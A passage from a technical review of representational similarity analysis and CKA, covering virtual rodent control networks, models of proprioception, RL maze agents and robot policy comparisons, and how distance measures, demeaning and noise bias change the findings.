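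The weak match to forces gives Aldarondo's reading little support, though it does not show that the reading is wrong. A better test would be to train the same kind of network on a body that takes forces as commands and check whether the last policy layer then matches those forces. Bhattasali and colleagues have built such a body. It keeps the 38 degrees of freedom but replaces the position actuators with torque actuators, so that researchers can compare different ways of connecting a controller to the body. They found that the choice of connection substantially affected how well their own controller, modelled on the spinal cord, learned to walk. The choice probably also affects the geometry of the layers.

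A linear decoder could recover forces from a layer even if forces don't dominate the distances between its activity patterns. Merel and colleagues therefore go too far here when they write that the strength of the match directly reflects how well a linear decoder could distinguish the conditions.

### Does a layer treat a movement the same way in different tasks?

The rat runs in the maze, in the corridor and towards the orbs, and the researchers tested whether a layer arranges such movements in the same way in each task. To compare two tasks, they kept only the clusters that occurred in both, averaged the layer's activity for each cluster in each task, and computed the CKA between the two resulting tables. This compares a layer with itself, so the feature set was used only to define the conditions.

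The geometry of the last policy layer was similar between the maze and two-tap tasks and between the maze and corridor tasks, but the geometry of the core was not. Policy layers were most consistent across tasks when the clusters came from fast features, while the core varied between tasks for almost all feature sets. This fits the paper's interpretation that the core turns sensory information into a signal about the current task and directs the policy, which reuses the same movements across tasks.

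On its own, a high CKA does not show that the policy reuses the same activity patterns. Because CKA ignores rotations and shifts of the whole set of patterns, a layer could use entirely different units for running in the maze and running in the corridor and still score 1, as long as the distances between the conditions stayed in proportion. Two other observations make reuse more plausible. When the researchers plotted the activity patterns from all the tasks on one two-dimensional map, the policy's patterns overlapped across some tasks, while the core's were largely separate. When they aligned strides from different tasks, the individual units of the last policy layer peaked in largely the same order over about 200 milliseconds.

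Networks with only one policy layer showed a marked increase in similarity across tasks. Merel and colleagues suggest that a network with less capacity has to rely on a smaller, shared set of representations. That may be right, but the single layer also differs in position, because it both receives the core's output and produces the motor commands, while a three-layer policy does these in different layers.

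### Silencing and activating units

RSA cannot show whether the network uses what a layer represents, so the researchers also intervened in its activity. In the two-tap task, they studied two trained networks, one that habitually reared to reach the orb and one that habitually made a spinning jump. They ranked the units by how much their activity changed during the habitual movement. Then they took groups of units and held each unit at its average value for the period between the taps, which removes the unit's variation without switching it off.

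Silencing 64 units in the last policy layer, half of the total, disrupted the spinning jump. In the example shown, the rat could not perform it at all. Silencing units in the core left the jump mostly intact, but the rat sometimes jumped and missed the orb. At several levels of silencing, silencing core units also reduced the task success rate less than silencing policy units did.

In the opposite experiment, the researchers tried to trigger a movement. They recorded a layer's average activity over the course of a spin, then wrote that sequence into the layer while the rat was doing something else. During the two-tap task, this could make the rat spin as it normally did when searching the maze. Whether it worked depended on the animal's posture and what it was doing at the time. Activating layers closer to the motor output triggered spins more reliably. Activating the core rarely did, and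 instead produced sporadic dashes much like the searching runs that many of the networks made in the maze.

These experiments support the broad division of labour. The policy's activity is needed for the form of a movement, while the core's activity has more to do with where the movement is aimed and which behaviour the animal is performing. The dashes are the most informative result because they show that the core contributes something specific, whereas the silencing results alone could just mean that the core matters less.

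The support for the RSA findings is weaker. Every motor command passes through the last policy layer, so clamping half of its units would probably disrupt a difficult jump whatever the layer represented. Silencing 64 units chosen at random would help show whether the selected units had a special role in the jump. The researchers also chose the units for their activity during a behaviour, not for carrying fast kinematics, so the outcome would look much the same if the layer were arranged by posture or target position.

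To test the match to fast kinematics, one would have to change only the part of the layer's activity that varies with them, then check whether the quick movements within a stride change while the route and rhythm stay the same. Testing the gradient within three-layer policies would require doing this in both the first and last layers, for slow and fast features separately. Triggering spins more reliably from later layers does not establish the gradient, because a layer nearer the output has fewer steps in which its influence can be lost.

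## What has the method shown in other networks that sense or control movement?

The virtual rodent learned its own way of moving, so Merel and colleagues had no real animal making the same movements to compare it with. Several of them then helped to train networks to copy real rats whose neurons the team had recorded. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) found that the similarities between behaviours in these networks' layers matched those in the rats' neural activity more closely than the similarities in any measured feature of the movement did.

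### Network layers and neurons in real rats

The rats moved freely in a round arena while six cameras filmed them and electrodes recorded from one of two brain areas involved in movement, the motor cortex or the deeper dorsolateral striatum. The recordings cover 607 hours, with three rats for each area. The original article counted 843 neurons in motor cortex and 1,249 in the striatum, but a software bug had made the quality filters discard many good neurons. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025), in *Author Correction*, raised the counts to 1,177 and 2,654. They repeated the analyses and report that the conclusions still hold, with effects of similar size.

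At each time step, the network receives the current state of the simulated body and the real rat's movements over the next fraction of a second (100 milliseconds in most versions). An encoder compresses these inputs into 60 numbers, and a decoder turns those numbers into commands for the 38 controllable joints. This kind of network is an inverse dynamics model, which computes the action that will take the body from its current state to a desired one.

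For the RSA, the researchers sorted the recording into behaviours by k-means with 100 clusters, using the height, speed and rhythm of points on the rat's body. They used the same clusters for all features, layers and neurons, so the scores for joint angles and forces refer to the same conditions, unlike those of the earlier virtual rodent. They calculated crossnobis distances by splitting each behaviour's occurrences into odd and even ones. They compared RDMs with a whitened cosine similarity, which accounts for the noise shared between distances.

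Network layers matched the RDMs of both brain areas better than joint angles, joint speeds, body-point positions, body-point speeds or forces did. The comparison put the networks at a disadvantage, because the simulated rat's movements deviated slightly from the real rat's, while the movement features came from the real rat.

An encoding model of single neurons gave a similar result. Posture predicted the neurons better than the other movement features did, but the network's activity predicted them better still, especially activity in the first layer of the decoder. Timing may account for some of this advantage. Joint angles predicted neurons best when the researchers paired the neurons' activity with the posture about 200 milliseconds later. The network's activity predicted them best with almost no shift, which makes sense because the network's input already contains the near future. Averaging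 over whole behaviours blurs such short delays, so they should matter less for the RDMs than for the encoding model.

Many of these networks output torques directly, so researchers could use them to find out whether layers near the output match forces when the network has to specify forces. The reported results don't show whether they do, because they compare layers and forces with neurons rather than with each other.

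### Is it the inverse dynamics?

Networks that imitated the rats better also matched the neurons better. In the original figures, performance accounted for 44–63% of the differences in average similarity, depending on the brain area and on whether performance meant the imitation reward or the time the simulated rat lasted before failing. This correlation does not show that better control produces more brain-like layers, because the networks also differed in design. For example, those with recurrent decoders imitated best, and recurrence could make a layer more brain-like for reasons other than better imitation.

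Aldarondo and colleagues therefore trained two other kinds of network on states and actions taken from their best imitator. A forward model predicted the body's next state from its current state and action. A forecasting model predicted future states from past ones, without actions. Neither matched the neural RDMs as well as the inverse dynamics model. This is useful evidence because all three kinds of network dealt with the same movements and compressed them into 60 numbers. But the researchers acknowledge that the controls learned from correct answers while the imitator learned by trial and error, which may also affect the layers. They also note that a forward model inside a complete controller might look different from one trained alone.

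In another experiment, the researchers trained networks on simulated bodies with half to twice the normal mass, or with a head that was too light or too heavy for the body. The same movement then requires different forces, so if a network matches the neurons because it has learned the right dynamics, training it on the wrong body should weaken the match. The encoding models often did get worse, but the RSA scores fell only occasionally, so RSA supports this explanation less than the encoding models do.

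Almani and colleagues compared neurons with layers of the encoder and decoder, which produce the action, although they describe these layers as "policy and value network activity". A separate network predicts reward, so the study offers no parallel to the core of the earlier virtual rodent.

The researchers also built RDMs from the variation that averaging normally removes. The encoder gives each of its 60 numbers a mean and a spread, then uses them to draw a random value. The spreads changed from behaviour to behaviour, and their RDM resembled one built from the variability of the neurons' activity over one-second windows. To test whether this pattern of spreads matters for control, the researchers made all the spreads equal, or swapped large spreads with small ones, while holding the total noise constant. Both changes worsened imitation and caused more failures. These interventions tested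 the pattern RSA had found only in the network, not in the brain.

### Could a better movement feature have won?

Aldarondo and colleagues raise two objections to explaining neural activity by movement features. The laws of physics make the features correlate with one another, and a list of features can describe a movement but cannot produce it. The first objection is serious for RSA, because an RDM for speed will often resemble one for force.

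The same correlations make it hard to say why the network did better. Its layers combine many features, and the researchers concede that some combination of measurable features should predict the neurons just as well. They think the network finds such a combination by learning how to move the body. The comparison shows that the network predicted the neurons better than each of five feature sets taken alone, but it doesn't rule out a simpler description of the movement that nobody tried.

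In a small study of robot models, *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions*, Jadhav (2026) worked with a network that turns the change between two video frames into codes from a list of 128. A robot's policy can then decode its actions from these codes. The network received robot video and drawings made by a macaque monkey. Part of its training pushed it to arrange about 13 drawn shapes as neurons in the monkey's ventral premotor cortex did. Jadhav then used RSA to test the network on five shapes left out of that part of the training.

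The network's RSA score was 0.52, compared with 0.20–0.26 for versions trained without brain data and at most 0.43 for 100 random encodings of the pen's path. But the direction of the pen in the first quarter of the stroke scored 0.65 without any training, so those comparisons do not establish that the network had picked up something in premotor cortex beyond the motion of the pen.

This simple variable does so well because the neural data end 0.2 seconds after the pen starts moving, while a typical stroke lasts 0.8–1.0 seconds. The neurons' RDM therefore mostly reflects how a stroke begins, so Jadhav does not claim to find structure beyond kinematics.

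The training effect is also uncertain. Five shapes give only ten distances, all the neurons came from one monkey, and Jadhav trained each version once. A version trained on brain data with shuffled shape labels still scored 0.41, possibly because the shuffling put patterns from the held-out shapes into its training data.

### Recognising a letter by feel

The networks in these comparisons all either produced movements or encoded them for a robot. In *Contrasting action and posture coding with hierarchical deep neural network models of proprioception* (2023), Sandbrink, Mamidanna and colleagues studied networks that only sense movement. Proprioception is the sense of the body's own position and motion. Much of it comes from muscle spindles, sensors that respond to a muscle's length and how fast that length is changing.

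The researchers simulated an arm being moved passively through the shapes of 20 handwritten letters. They varied the size, slant, speed and position of the writing, and calculated the length and speed of 25 muscles during each movement. One group of networks learned to identify the letter from these signals, and another group with the same designs learned to estimate the position of the hand. Both groups did well. The best design of one type identified 98.9% of letters correctly, and the same design trained on hand position was off by 0.22 cm on average.

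To find where the letters become distinct, the researchers took 200 movements for each letter and treated each movement as a condition, giving 4,000 conditions. They computed a layer RDM using the correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two activity patterns. They then compared it with the RDM of an ideal observer, an imaginary system that responds only to the letter's identity. This category RDM has a 0 for two movements that trace the same letter and a 1 for all other pairs, about 95% of the total.

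The similarity to the ideal observer rose only towards the last layers. Some rise was expected, because a simple linear readout must identify the letter from the last layer's activity. How late the rise came is more interesting, because the training does not determine it.

Early layers can score low and still contain information about the letter. A linear classifier applied directly to the muscle signals could tell two letters apart 86.6% of the time on average (chance is 50%), although sorting all 20 letters at once worked poorly. The muscle signals also depend on the position and size of the writing, so the signals for one letter written in two places can differ more than the signals for two different letters written in the same place.

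The researchers also used CKA to compare networks with each other. Networks trained to recognise letters resembled their untrained versions in the first few layers but differed from them in the middle and final layers. Networks trained on the two tasks also differed from each other, increasingly so in deeper layers. The similarity in early layers is partly due to the setup, because both networks in a pair began with the same random weights and received the same input.

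CKA showed networks trained on letters and networks trained on position diverging mainly in the deeper layers, but the number of units tuned to direction already differed significantly in the first layer. The researchers counted a unit as tuned to direction if the direction of the hand's movement explained more than 20% of the variation in its activity. Networks trained on letters had many such units in their early and middle layers, while networks trained on position had almost none.

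Direction tuning was about as common in untrained networks as in networks trained to recognise letters, so learning letters does not create it. The muscle signals already depend on direction, and that dependence is still present after they pass through random weights. The tuning remains after training on letters but disappears when a network is trained on position instead.

Training on letters makes the spread of preferred directions in the middle layers more even, as it is among neurons in the touch and body-sense area of the monkey cortex. Sandbrink and colleagues use this evenness to suggest that real proprioception serves to recognise actions as well as to report posture. They used RSA to find where the network represented the letters, not to make that comparison with the brain. Examining single units would not have shown where the letters were represented, because practically no unit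 was specific to one letter, even in the final layer.

### How the training goal shapes the geometry

The core of the virtual rodent learned to predict reward, while its policy learned to choose actions. This difference alone might give two layers different geometries. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) tested a similar idea with two networks that had the same design up to their outputs and solved the same maze. One learned by DQN, which estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The other learned by PPO, which adjusts the choice of actions directly and predicts reward only as an aid.

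Each position in the maze was one condition. The researchers computed the cosine similarity between the activity patterns for every pair of positions, after subtracting the mean. They did not correlate this table with a variable RDM. Instead, they averaged the similarity over two kinds of pairs and compared each average with that of all pairs:

- **Same action:** the best move is the same in both positions, such as "go up".
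- **Symmetric:** the positions are equivalent once one relabels the moves. In a square of four cells with the goal in one corner, the two cells next to the goal are symmetric, although the agent must go up from one and right from the other.

DQN gave symmetric positions similar activity patterns, but not positions that shared a best action. PPO did the reverse. Overlap between the two kinds of pairs cannot explain PPO's result, since only 5% of the same-action pairs were also symmetric. The two methods also collect data differently, so the researchers trained a third network with a method that estimates reward like DQN but collects data like PPO. It resembled DQN, which suggests that the training goal caused the difference.

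DQN's layers may follow expected reward rather than the maze's symmetry. Symmetric positions in this maze have the same expected reward, so a layer that represented only expected reward would also treat them alike. The researchers say that the two patterns coincide here, so both descriptions fit the results equally well.

The contrast was less clear in a task with simple physics, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Both methods produced similar patterns for states that called for the same action, but only DQN also produced similar patterns for mirror-image states. The researchers suggest simulated walking bodies as a next step. The maze result makes it more plausible that the virtual rodent's core and policy differ because of what each learned to do, but it doesn't show whether that difference would be between slow and fast movements.

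Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, compared whole sequences of activity rather than single patterns. Their recurrent networks repeated the same maze or video game level many times and kept their memory between attempts. After a few attempts, the activity settled into a closed loop that it followed on each later attempt and returned to after a small disturbance. The similarity between behaviours correlated strongly with the similarity between the geometry of their loops.

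This approach keeps the order of events, which averaging over a behaviour removes, and it would suit a gait well. The correlation is harder to interpret, since an agent that takes similar routes also sees similar things on the way. The loops may therefore resemble each other partly because the inputs do.

### Robot policies compared with each other

Recent work on robots mostly uses CKA to compare one layer or network with another. The networks are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. These comparisons don't include any measured variable, so they can show where a change occurs but not what the layers represent.

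*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compares two versions of one such model, one trained to output actions as discrete symbols and the other as continuous numbers. Their layers became less similar with depth, mostly in the final third of the network. Versions with the same output format but trained on different sets of tasks were much more alike, with a CKA of 0.973–0.992 even near the end. The output format changed the late layers more than the choice of tasks did, at least on the 30 images used to compare the task sets.

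*Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) tracks how a model's activity for one task changes as it learns further tasks, both in familiar conditions and in conditions outside the training data. The CKA scores for the two sets of conditions differed by at most 0.02 in the part of the model that processes images, and by much more in the parts that combine images with language and generate actions.

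*Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think* (2026) uses CKA to choose which layers to remove. The method treats neighbouring layers with a high CKA as redundant and removes some of them, cutting the depth by up to 66%. This can be a sensible way to save computation, but a high score does not prove that a layer is dispensable, because the layer may make a small change to the geometry that the next layers depend on.

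### Conditions, distances and depth

The studies differ so much in what they compared that their results by depth cannot simply be combined:

| Study | One condition | Distance or similarity | Compared with | Result by depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldarondo and colleagues | A behaviour, averaged | Crossnobis | Neurons | First decoder layer best, in the regression |
| Sandbrink and colleagues | A single arm movement | Correlation distance | Ideal observer of letters | Match rises only in the last layers |
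| Halvagal and colleagues | A single state | Cosine | Pairs with the same action or symmetry | In the game Pong, PPO groups states by action only in later layers |
| *Not All Features Are Created Equal* | A single sample of activity | Linear CKA | Another version of the network | Versions diverge mostly in the final third |

The choice of condition depends on the question. Sandbrink and colleagues could not have averaged the 200 movements for each letter, because that would have left 20 conditions, one per letter. The ideal observer's RDM would then contain only ones off the diagonal, with no variation to correlate with. Aldarondo and colleagues could average because they asked how behaviours differ from one another. But their RDMs cannot show whether a layer distinguishes the start of a stride from its end, the kind of detail that set the policy apart from the core in the earlier virtual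 rodent.

Three of the four studies found the clearest effects near the output, because training most directly shapes the last layers around what a network has to produce, which in these studies was letters, game actions or action formats. A difference between layers is more informative when the training goal does not predict it. For example, in the maze network trained with PPO, the branch that predicted reward also arranged positions by the best action, even though its task was to estimate how much reward lay ahead.

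## How does the choice of distance measure change the answer?

The studies of networks that sense or control movement used crossnobis distance, correlation distance, cosine similarity and linear CKA, and some of their findings might have been different with another measure. In RSA, the analyst chooses both the distance between conditions and the statistic that compares the RDMs. CKA fixes both by definition, as Khaous and Wisniewski point out. That makes CKA scores easier to reproduce, but the fixed choices may not suit the question.

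### Five distances

Let a and b be the activity patterns for two conditions in a layer with P units. Their inner product is a·b, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared values.

| Distance | Formula | What leaves it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | ‖a − b‖ | Adding the same pattern to every condition |
| Cosine | 1 − a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) | Making a whole pattern stronger or weaker |
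| Correlation | Cosine distance after subtracting from each pattern its own mean over the units | Making a whole pattern stronger or weaker, or raising all its units equally |
| Mahalanobis | √[(a − b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − b)] | Adding the same pattern to every condition, or rescaling a unit |
| Crossnobis | (a₁ − b₁)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a₂ − b₂) / P | The same changes as for Mahalanobis and, on average, noise |

Σ is a table whose diagonal holds each unit's noise variance and whose other entries show how the noise in two units varies together. If the noise is independent between units, Mahalanobis distance divides each unit's difference by the standard deviation of that unit's noise before computing the Euclidean distance. Crossnobis distance is a version of squared Mahalanobis distance that takes one difference from each of two independent halves of the data, marked 1 and 2.

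Cosine and correlation distance ignore the overall strength of a pattern, which may be what encodes speed. In the four-behaviour example, walking is (1, 0) and running is (4, 0). The two patterns point in the same direction, so their cosine distance is 0 even though their speeds differ by 30 cm/s. Grooming is (0, 0), which has no direction, so its cosine distance to the other behaviours is undefined.

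### Multiplying one unit by ten

With Euclidean distance, the example layer scored 0.94 for speed and −0.09 for head height. Now multiply the activation of unit 2 by ten, so that rearing becomes (0, 10) and the other three behaviours stay the same. Alternatively, standardise the original units by dividing each by its standard deviation over the four behaviours, which is 1.64 for unit 1 and 0.43 for unit 2. The six distances and the Spearman scores are then:

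| Pair or score | Original | Unit 2 × 10 | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk–run | 3 | 3 | 1.83 |
| Walk–rear | 1.41 | 10.05 | 2.39 |
| Walk–groom | 1 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Run–rear | 4.12 | 10.77 | 3.36 |
| Run–groom | 4 | 4 | 2.44 |
| Rear–groom | 1 | 10 | 2.31 |
| **Score for speed** | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| **Score for head height** | −0.09 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

A linear readout would recover exactly the same information from all three versions, even though the layer seems to track speed in the original and head height after the multiplication. Speed is always proportional to unit 1. For head height, the best-fitting weight on unit 2 is about 12.8 in the original layer and 1.28 after the multiplication, and the predictions are identical. This holds only without regularisation, which penalises large weights and so makes small activations harder to use.

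The next layer of a network can compensate in the same way, by dividing its weights on unit 2 by ten. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) argues more generally that a hidden layer's coordinates are not uniquely defined, but that Euclidean and cosine measures depend on them. Two networks could therefore behave identically but have different RSA scores.

An RSA score reflects whichever variable dominates the distances, so a variable that accounts for little of them is hard to detect. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) measured this using objects described along many dimensions. Broad dimensions such as "animal-related" varied a lot between objects, while "fluffy/soft" and "orange" varied little. RSA's power to detect a dimension dropped sharply when that dimension varied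 little. A method that isolated each dimension before testing it kept a high detection rate.

The size of an activation matters more when there is noise. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, show that under Gaussian noise, the inner products between activity patterns determine how well any feature can be decoded. If every unit had the same noise, multiplying the signal in unit 2 by ten would make rearing much easier to recognise. The multiplication would make no difference if the noise grew with the signal or if there were no noise, so in a network without internal noise, a small activation can be as usable as a large one.

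Standardising the units, by subtracting each unit's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, prevents a few of them from dominating the distance. This was the simplest remedy in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), which found that a few units with high variance and means far from zero dominated cosine similarity in language models. But as with posture measurements, standardising is a choice of weighting. In the example, it shrinks speed's lead over head height from 1.03 to 0.27. Both versions are worth reporting, especially if standardising changes the order of the variables.

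Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to noisier units. Rescaling a unit rescales its noise equally, so the distance stays the same. In a network that controls a body, however, the analyst would usually have to estimate this "noise" from the variation within each behaviour, much of which may be useful. For example, a unit that follows the phase of a stride varies widely during running, so Mahalanobis distance would reduce its weight. That may be fine for comparing running with grooming, but not for finding the layer that tracks the quick movements within a stride.

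### Subtracting a mean

Cosine and correlation distance measure angles, which depend on where zero is. Suppose both units in the original example have a resting activation of 1. Walking becomes (2, 1), running (5, 1), rearing (1, 2) and grooming (1, 1). The Euclidean distances do not change. Cosine distance is now defined for all pairs and gives scores of 0.40 for speed and 0.68 for head height, so the layer appears to track head height. If we first subtract each unit's mean over the four behaviours, the cosine scores become 0.88 and −0.26, and the layer appears to track speed again.

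Neuroscientists often call this subtraction demeaning, and CKA always includes it as its centring step. In the example, demeaning removed a resting level unrelated to behaviour, but it can also create a misleading result.

Revsine, Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Model for Discordant and Concordant Results in Human Neuroimaging Studies*, investigated a disagreement about the fusiform face area. Some studies had found that it treats mirror-image views of a face, such as the left and right profiles, as alike, and others had not. The team, which included Fernando Ramírez, who had warned about demeaning in earlier work, reanalysed brain scans of eight people looking at faces from five angles. They compared the scans with two RDMs. In the viewpoint RDM, distance grew with the angle between two heads. In the mirror RDM, mirror-image views counted as alike. The average rank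 correlations in the fusiform face area were:

| Analysis | Viewpoint | Mirror symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation distance | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Correlation distance after demeaning | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.02 | 0.19 |

So the same scans support opposite conclusions. The reversal is clearest between the first and last rows, both of which show a statistically significant difference between the two RDMs. After demeaning, only the mirror RDM scored significantly above zero, but the difference between the two RDMs was not significant.

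Revsine and colleagues attribute the reversal to the strength of the responses. Frontal views tend to produce a stronger response than profiles, partly because the photographs differ in brightness and contrast. The responses to the two profiles are similar in strength, which reduces the Euclidean distance between them. Correlation distance ignores strength, but demeaning, which subtracts the average pattern, makes it depend on strength. The subtraction leaves the strong frontal response on one side of zero and both weak profile responses on the other, so the profile patterns point in a similar direction. A layer that controls movement could produce the same effect if it were most active when the animal ran straight ahead. Left and right turns would look alike because both activated the layer less.

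In another case, leaving the mean in caused the problem. Some studies have reported that untrained vision networks match the early visual area V1 better than trained ones do. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention*, Leutenegger (2026) tested one such result from their own earlier work. They crossed four ways of normalising the network's units with three distances (Euclidean, cosine and correlation) and three ways of normalising the brain data. Only 28 of the 36 combinations were distinct, because centring does not change Euclidean distances.

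In scans of three people, the untrained network was clearly ahead in 5 of the 28 analyses and clearly behind in 9. The other 14 were inconclusive. The untrained network's original lead of 0.030 fell to 0.005 when Leutenegger removed the average response profile that all the images shared. In a second data set with eight people, none of the 28 analyses favoured the untrained network when the brain data had their standard normalisation. With raw brain data, it led by 0.116 in all eight people, but only in the analysis that combined correlation distance with unnormalised network units.

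That lead also came from response strength. With the shared profile left in, the RDMs mostly reflected how strongly each image activated V1 or the network, especially for the untrained network. Removing the shared profile from both RDMs changed the lead from 0.116 to −0.009. A regression predicted the brain responses better from the trained network's activity than from the untrained network's in both data sets. Leutenegger recommends centring or normalising the brain data within each session and reporting whether this changes the ranking of the models.

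The right treatment depends on how the unwanted activity enters the pattern, which is why these two results seem to recommend opposite things. If a stronger response multiplies the whole pattern, correlation distance removes the difference and demeaning brings it back. If every condition contains the same added profile, demeaning removes it. Real data may contain both effects. Euclidean distance doesn't depend on where zero is set, but it keeps differences in response strength, which may be what the study is about or may be a confound.

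There is another mean that an analyst can subtract, namely the average over all units within a single pattern. Correlation distance includes this step. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?*, show that it can correct a distortion in brain scans. A voxel adds up the activity of many neurons, each with a weight w that is never negative. For two true patterns x and y, the expected squared distance per voxel is

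Var(w) × ‖x − y‖² + E(w)² × (Σx − Σy)²

where Var(w) is the variance of the weights, E(w) is their mean, and Σx and Σy are the total activity in the two patterns. The term on the left is proportional to the true squared distance. The term on the right counts differences in total activity a second time, because averaging cancels many of the finer differences between neurons but not a change in the total. Subtracting each measured pattern's mean over the voxels makes the extra term disappear. Surprisingly, this does not erase the true difference in total activity. The remaining distances are, on average, proportional to the true ones.

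In simulations, removing the pattern mean greatly improved the match to the true geometry when the measurements resembled voxels, but made it slightly worse when they came from randomly sampled individual neurons. Scaling every pattern to the same variance, which correlation distance also does, reduced accuracy in both cases. One reason is that two weak patterns made up mostly of noise are nearly uncorrelated, so their correlation distance is close to 1 even if nothing distinguishes the conditions.

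This result supports subtracting each pattern's mean in brain scans but not in network layers, where the analyst usually has every unit and there is no averaging to correct. It doesn't contradict Revsine and colleagues, because they criticise subtracting each unit's mean across conditions and explicitly exempt subtracting the mean within a pattern. For a layer, correlation distance makes sense mainly when overall activation is irrelevant to the question. Sandbrink and colleagues used it for networks that recognised letters from arm movements, and repeating the analysis with Euclidean distance would show whether the late rise in the match to letter identity depends on that choice.

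### Noise makes distances too large

Even if two conditions have the same true activity pattern, averages taken from limited data will differ slightly. Squaring the difference makes it positive whichever way the error goes, so noise increases the measured distance on average. For squared Euclidean distance, the expected measured distance is the true distance plus the error variance of the difference between the two averages (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020, *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*).

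If all conditions have equal and independent errors, every squared distance grows by the same amount. Pearson and rank correlations ignore a constant shift, so the bias does little harm. But behaviours in a free recording rarely last equally long. Consider a layer of 128 units that carries no information about behaviour, in which each activation varies with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the rat walks and runs for 3,000 independent moments each but rears for only 30. The expected squared distances are

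Walk–run: 128 × (1/3,000 + 1/3,000) ≈ 0.09

Run–rear: 128 × (1/3,000 + 1/30) ≈ 4.3

The estimated distance between rearing and running is about 50 times the distance between walking and running, though the true distances are all zero. The layer would seem to track head height only because the rat rarely reared. The bias is even larger in a real recording, because neighbouring moments are similar and 30 of them contain fewer than 30 independent observations.

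Cross-validation removes this bias. The analyst divides the occurrences of each behaviour into two halves and computes the difference between two behaviours separately in each half. The analyst then multiplies the two differences unit by unit and adds the products to get a cross-validated squared distance. Because the errors in the two halves are independent, their products average to zero. For example, if a unit's true activation is the same for both behaviours but the measured difference is +0.2 in one half and −0.1 in the other, the product is −0.02. Negative values must stay in the analysis because replacing them with zero would bring the bias back.

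The two halves of the data must contain separate occurrences of a behaviour, as they did when Aldarondo and colleagues computed crossnobis distances. Odd and even time steps from the same bout of rearing would share most of their error, so splitting the data that way would remove little of the bias.

Cross-validation makes the distances more variable. When the data are split into M independent parts, the variance that comes from noise alone grows by a factor of M/(M − 1), so it doubles with two parts and grows by a ninth with ten. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated pure noise in which neighbouring conditions had slightly correlated errors (a correlation of 0.15). Given two wrong models, ordinary distances with Pearson correlation favoured the same one in about 77% of simulations, while cross-validated distances with cosine similarity favoured each equally often. When the errors were independent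 and equal, ordinary distances identified the correct model more often than cross-validated ones.

A deterministic network always produces the same activity for the same input and internal state. If each condition is a single fixed input, as in the maze study by Halvagal and colleagues, its pattern has no measurement error for cross-validation to correct. If the condition is "running", its pattern is an average over the recorded moments of running, and another recording of the same network would give a different average. Cross-validation is therefore useful when the claim is about running in general rather than the recorded moments.

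### Comparing the two RDMs

The analyst then has to choose a statistic for comparing the layer RDM with the variable RDM. Besides Pearson and Spearman correlation, one option is Kendall's τ_a, which takes every pair of distances and checks whether both RDMs agree on which is larger:

τ_a = (agreements − disagreements) / number of pairs of distances

The six distances in the example make 15 such pairs. For speed, 12 pairs agree and 3 contain a tie, so τ_a is 12/15 = 0.80. The original layer has these scores:

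| Comparison | Speed | Head height |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.98 | −0.21 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.94 | −0.09 |
| Kendall's τ_a | 0.80 | −0.07 |
| Linear CKA | 0.998 | 0.28 |

Speed is the better match under all four statistics, whereas rescaling a unit reversed the result. The τ_a value is lower because it is on a different scale, not because the match is worse.

Ordinary correlations and cosine similarity treat the distances as independent, but distances that share a condition also share its error. If the average for rearing is slightly wrong, every distance to rearing is wrong too. Suppose the averages have equal, independent Gaussian errors and no true differences. The walk–rear and run–rear differences both contain the error in rearing, so they have a correlation of 0.5 within each unit. Squaring the differences to get distances reduces the correlation to 0.25, the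 value Diedrichsen and colleagues derive. Walk–rear and run–groom share no condition, so their errors are uncorrelated.

The problem grows with the number of conditions. The average of all the distances is the least certain part of the RDM, and with 40 conditions, its direction has 40 times as much error variance as most others. Whitening corrects for this by giving less weight to the parts of the RDM that vary most through error. Diedrichsen and colleagues combine it with cross-validated distances in the whitened unbiased cosine similarity:

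WUC = dᵀV⁻¹m / √[(dᵀV⁻¹d) × (mᵀV⁻¹m)]

Here d is the list of cross-validated squared distances in the layer, and m is the list of squared distances that the variable predicts. V describes how the errors in d vary together. It is calculated as if all the true distances were zero, which avoids having to estimate the true geometry first.

Diedrichsen and colleagues tested whitening on simulated brain data based on published experiments, two of which involved finger movements. One model derived the geometry from muscle activity and the other from how people naturally use their fingers. For five single fingers, the two models' RDMs correlated at 0.85, so they were hard to tell apart. Whitening clearly made choosing between models more accurate, often close to the best possible accuracy, and it helped more when there were more conditions.

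The whitened cosine is identical to linear CKA when the squared distances are not cross-validated and the noise is equal and independent. The analysis of the virtual rodent used linear CKA, so it already accounted for the dependence between distances, but linear CKA does not remove the bias from noise. That bias could matter for the analysis's 50 clusters if some contained far fewer moments than others.

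Neither linear CKA nor the whitened unbiased cosine has a natural baseline of zero for an unrelated variable. Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend comparing each score with that of a null model in which all conditions are equally far apart. In the example, this null model has a linear CKA of 0.61, although it contains no information about how the behaviours differ. Speed scores much higher than the null model, but head height scores only 0.28, which here is not evidence of even a weak match.

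These comparisons all exclude the diagonal of the RDM. A simulation in *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* (2017) confirms that including it can create correlations between unrelated data sets. The paper recommends estimating the diagonal from repeated measurements of the same condition instead of assuming that it is zero. The estimate helps check whether the other distances are reliable before RDMs are compared. If two halves of the rearing data are as far apart as rearing and grooming, the rear–groom distance is unreliable.

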